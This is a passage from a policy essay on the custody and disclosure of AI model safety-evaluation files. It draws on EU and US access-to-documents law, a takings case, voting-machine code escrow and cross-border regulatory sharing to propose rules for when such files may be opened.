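| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 64% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% |

The developer already holds the file, so a first deposit raises the yearly risk from 2% to 4% in this example. The ten-year column matters most for the few items that stay dangerous, such as a method for growing a pathogen. After ten years, a thief would gain almost nothing from Model K's scores.

Some holders are less careful than others, and one careless holder can account for most of the total risk. If four of the five have a 2% yearly risk and the fifth has a 10% risk, the yearly chance of a theft rises to 17%. The holders' risks are also correlated, because five agencies that use the same file-sharing software could all have their copies stolen in the same week.

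### A copy in Brussels or a visit to the developer

Officials could avoid making another copy by reading the file at the developer's offices or through a connection to the developer's computers. But they would lose some independence, because the developer could watch which pages they opened and guess what worried them. They also couldn't compare five companies' tests side by side, and they might lose the evidence if the developer collapsed. Few members of the public travelled to the chemical reading rooms, but officials would probably travel if reading the file were their job.

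The EU has partly addressed this for tests of the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission will use its powers under the AI Act, lets officials request as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and the computers that run the model. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what they do. They don't need to take the weights to Brussels to run these tests, and it would be safer not to.

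I would expect the best arrangement to divide the file by how much a thief could do with it.

The AI Office would keep a copy of Model K's scores, thresholds and reasons for release. Officials need these every day, and they would be of little use to a thief. The hazardous question, the transcripts and the three wordings would stay with the developer, and officials would inspect them there.

That leaves the most dangerous evidence with the company that has the strongest reason to lose it. An encrypted copy can protect against this. The developer encrypts the sensitive pages and splits the key into five shares, each held by a separate body. Any three shares rebuild the key, while two reveal nothing about it. If each holder faces the same 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance that thieves get at least three shares in one year is about 1 in 13,000, provided the risks are independent and the holders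 replace their shares every year. Officials couldn't use such a copy for daily work, since three bodies would have to cooperate each time, but it suits material that nobody should need to open unless something goes wrong.

### What European law lets outsiders read

A journalist or a competitor may also obtain a file lawfully by requesting it from the holder. Article 78 of the AI Act is the main protection against this. As the European Commission explains in the Code's transparency chapter, authorities that receive a developer's documentation must respect its trade secrets and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. *Recital 167* extends the duty of confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the Act. Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it, which is good for security but means the file may no longer exist when someone wants to open it in ten years.

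The EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, lets anyone living in the EU request documents that the Commission holds. Officials must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, and this exception would surely cover the three wordings. They must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours it. The 53% figure would have at most this second, weaker protection.

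Two drug companies invoked the commercial exception to challenge the EMA's decision to release reports from their applications. *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) describes how both lost. The companies wanted the court to treat each entire report as presumptively confidential. The court held that an agency may start from such a presumption but doesn't have to, and that a company must explain which passages would harm it if released, and how. A general fear that someone might misuse the data isn't enough. The company must also give its reasons before the agency decides, because the court won't consider explanations given later.

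The rulings help outsiders only if the agency wants to release the file. In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for the report in which X, the social network, assessed its own risks under the Digital Services Act. The Commission refused without assessing the report passage by passage, because it presumed that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation. X later published a redacted version, but the journalist still wanted the missing parts. More than two and a half years after the request, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found maladministration, but the Commission had already rejected her recommendation, and she can't overrule it.

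Someone who asked for a Model Report would probably have a harder time getting it. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the fact that platforms must publish their risk reports, whereas the Code requires only a summary to be published, and only where necessary. The Commission's procedural rules for AI cases also restrict who may see the case file, which gives the Commission another argument for presuming secrecy.

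Those same rules contain a better procedure for deciding what is secret. Once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, it can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and describe every cut. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret when there is an "overriding interest", after giving the company a week to object. This procedure now applies to evidence gathered for a possible fine. Applying it to every Model Report would give the AI Office roughly what the EMA already has for drug trials.

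### American secrecy after a case about groceries

The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court widened that exemption in 2019. The case arose when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked how much each shop received from the federal food-stamp programme. For 45 years, courts had usually required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

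Three justices partly dissented. Stephen Breyer, writing for them, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business, not just embarrassment. The difference matters for Model K, whose developer kept the 53% private. A testing centre that wanted the developer's cooperation would presumably promise to do the same, so the majority's test would protect the figure even if a competitor could do little with it.

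A separate 2016 law may bring back part of the old requirement, since it lets agencies withhold information only if they foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of “Competitive Harm”* (2022) explains that a federal appeals court read the law and the exemption together and required some competitive harm, though not substantial harm. The requester still lost because the court upheld the redactions. According to Justia's *Seife v. FDA, et al* (2022), the agencies had released over 45,000 pages about a drug for a neuromuscular disease. *Narrowing FOIA’s Exemption for Business Secrets*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, takes the more hopeful view that later appeal rulings can limit what companies hide.

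California's SB 53 specifically exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and summaries of risk from internal models from the state's public records law, without requiring proof that disclosure would cause harm. In return, the state's emergency office must publish anonymised, combined information on incidents every year from 2027. New York's general records law protects what a company submits if disclosure would substantially injure its competitive position, a test closer to the federal one used before 2019.

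### When disclosure takes a company's property

A legislature that promises to keep data secret may have to pay compensation if it later allows disclosure. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court considered whether that covers data in a regulator's files. Monsanto had given the EPA expensive studies of its pesticides so that it could sell the products. Congress then allowed the agency to publish health and safety data and, in some cases, to use one company's studies when evaluating another company's product.

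The court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether disclosure took that property depended on what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it filed each study:

| Date of filing | What the pesticide law promised | Would disclosure take property? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it destroyed the value of a trade secret |
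| After 30 September 1978 | Notice that the EPA could disclose the data | No |

Even for the middle period, the court wouldn't block disclosure in advance. Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

An AI law should therefore state the release conditions before the first developer files anything. If California promised in 2026 to keep reports secret and then decided in 2030 to open them, it might have to compensate the developers. Advance notice doesn't fully protect the state, though. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the companies would have known this when they filed their lists. A developer could argue that its training methods are like a cigarette recipe, but it would have more trouble explaining why a model's score on a biology test was valuable property.

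### Voting-machine code in escrow

North Carolina set release conditions in advance when it required voting-machine suppliers to put their software in escrow in 2005. A year earlier, machines in one county had run out of memory and lost more than 4,400 votes. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems*, a supplier must deposit all the relevant software, its documentation and a list of the programmers with an independent agent. The chief executive must swear that the deposited code is the code in the machines and ensure that this remains true. Wilfully breaking these rules is a felony.

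The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.7. Voting systems* allows some people to examine the code before anything goes wrong. The state election board, the state technology department, the county that buys the machines and the chairs of the recognised political parties may each appoint up to three people to do this, but not a competitor of the supplier. Including the parties was clever, because a party would want to report a flaw that its opponent would be happy to ignore.

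If the supplier goes bankrupt or fails to maintain the software as agreed, the agent must give the code to the county, which can then keep its machines running. The 2005 text, which Justia reproduces, already contained this condition.

Diebold, one of the largest suppliers, sued in November 2005 to avoid the escrow rule. Its main argument, according to DWW's *US states pulling out all stops to test voting machines*, was that it had licensed some of its software, including Microsoft Windows, from other companies and didn't have the source code. A spokesman quoted in Computerwoche's *Vendor pulls e-voting systems from certification in US state* also said nobody could meet the requirement to name all the engineers.

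The judge dismissed the case. Three days later the election board certified Diebold anyway, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that opposed the company in court. EFF then sued the board and lost, but the escrow deadline still applied, and Diebold withdrew from the state in December. EFF noted in a press release that Diebold's rival ES&S had said it could comply. ES&S became the only supplier left.

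Diebold's complaint about Windows had some merit, and AI developers could make a similar one. An outside laboratory may own the questions in Model K's biology test, and a cloud company may control part of the security around the weights. A deposit law should cover evidence that belongs to someone else, for example by letting the laboratory send its questions directly to the holder. But North Carolina's experience also suggests that a firm deadline can work when officials are tempted to be lenient. The result was less competition, which would be a more serious loss if the company that left a market were one of the few making frontier models.

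### Six events that could open an AI file

A county that needs working machines has an obvious use for the source code. The equivalent for an AI file is less obvious, because different events create different readers:

| Event | What could open | Who would read it first |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Tests, safeguards and release decisions related to the harm | Investigators |
| Court order | Whatever the court finds relevant | The parties' lawyers and experts |
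| False or misleading summary | The results that contradict it | Everyone |
| Developer's insolvency | The whole file | A new custodian |
| Model's retirement | Reasons for release, old tests that are harmless | Everyone |
| Fixed number of years | Whatever is no longer dangerous | Everyone |

After a serious incident, investigators need the records quickly. The EU Code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, already requires a developer to file its first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Filing that report could also give officials access to the relevant part of the file. After this summer's break-ins, they had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Filing shouldn't automatically make anything public, because that would give developers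 a new reason to call an incident a near miss. Publication could wait until the authority has established what happened and the developer has fixed the flaw.

Courts can order disclosure without any special scheme, and can limit it to lawyers and experts who agree to keep the material secret. But someone has to know what to ask for, and a person harmed with Model K's help might never learn that the 53% run existed. A public list of the tests in the file would help. Keeping the file for longer than the five-year period in California and New York would also help, because lawsuits over harms that develop slowly can start late.

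Of the events that could open the deposit, a false summary best fits its purpose but is the hardest to define. Every word in Model K's summary is true, but it leaves out the 53% result, so the condition would have to cover omissions that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. Someone other than the developer would have to judge that, and an official who had approved the summary would also be a poor choice. A small independent panel could hear the developer, decide within ten business days, and open only the missing result. The panel might bring most of its benefit without ever meeting, because a developer that expected an omitted result to come out would gain little by omitting it.

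If a company becomes insolvent, its file should move to a new custodian, but insolvency is no reason to make the file public. Whoever winds up the company has to raise money for its creditors, and its model weights and training methods may be its most valuable assets. The buyer might have weak security. Under American bankruptcy law, a contract term that takes effect only because a company has gone bankrupt is often unenforceable, so it would be safer to write the change of custodian into the statute, or to make the deposit well before the company is in trouble.

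A fixed date for opening the file is harder to evade than one tied to the model's retirement, which a developer could delay by keeping the model on sale to one customer. A retired model's secrets may also still work on its successor if the developer reused the filter. The reviewers' disagreement over Model K could be released after a year and its training methods after perhaps five, while the pathogen method would stay closed. The holder would have to justify any extension, as chemical companies now do after ten years.

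By the time the file is due for release, the developer may have discarded its records, as the Code allows after ten years, and officials may have deleted theirs under Article 78. A law that sets a release date should therefore require at least one holder to keep the file until then.

### Which country holds the file

Most of the developers are American, and their models are sold almost everywhere. If every government held a full copy of the safety file, the risk of theft would grow, as the table of holders above shows. But if only the US government held one, everyone else would depend on a government that has stopped publishing its findings.

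Even within the EU, the recipient hasn't always been clear. When OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 in May 2026, a Commission spokesperson couldn't yet say whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office or the Commission's digital department would receive it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

The choice of country also affects who can open the file. Each holder is subject to its own courts and access laws, so a determined reader will apply to the holder with the most open rules. The Cochrane team got its Tamiflu reports this way, from the European regulator after Roche had refused to provide them. Governments may also have their own uses for a file. A country's intelligence service might be more interested in Model K's ability to find software flaws than in getting those flaws repaired, so a developer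 could reasonably ask for a written ban on intelligence use before depositing the file.

Article 78 lets the Commission and EU governments exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. The drafting chairs urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions while respecting trade secrets. Drug regulators have shown that this is possible but slow. European and American regulators have exchanged some confidential information since 2003, but the FDA did not agree to share complete inspection reports, including trade secrets, until 2017. For AI, the holder of a deposit could start by sending its foreign counterparts only the root hash, the list of tests and its own conclusions, and letting their officials visit to read the rest.

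An agreement between regulators wouldn't override the Code's exception for national security. Measure 7.7 allows a developer to remove passages from its Model Report only if the removal is "required" by national security laws. On a natural reading, the developer can't remove a page just because American officials would prefer it or because the contents are commercially sensitive. It could remove classified material on weapons, and probably also the result of a classified cyber test under the American executive order, if the NSA had shared that result with the developer.

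Export controls are a harder case because they can restrict the transfer of technical information to foreigners, but a company can often apply for a licence. If Model K's developer never applied, it could claim that the law required the cut, and the AI Office could answer that the developer had chosen to make it. Measure 7.7 doesn't settle this point, and it doesn't require the developer to name the law it relies on or to ask its own government for permission to share.

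The AI Office could ask for both, along with a statement of how many results are missing and which risks they concern. If secrecy law forbids even that statement, the developer shouldn't be able to use the hidden test as evidence that its model is safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed the same rule for research papers. The rule would stop developers from relying on favourable results that nobody in Brussels can check, but it wouldn't reveal unfavourable ones. To find those, European officials would have to test the model themselves, with questions that American secrecy law doesn't cover.
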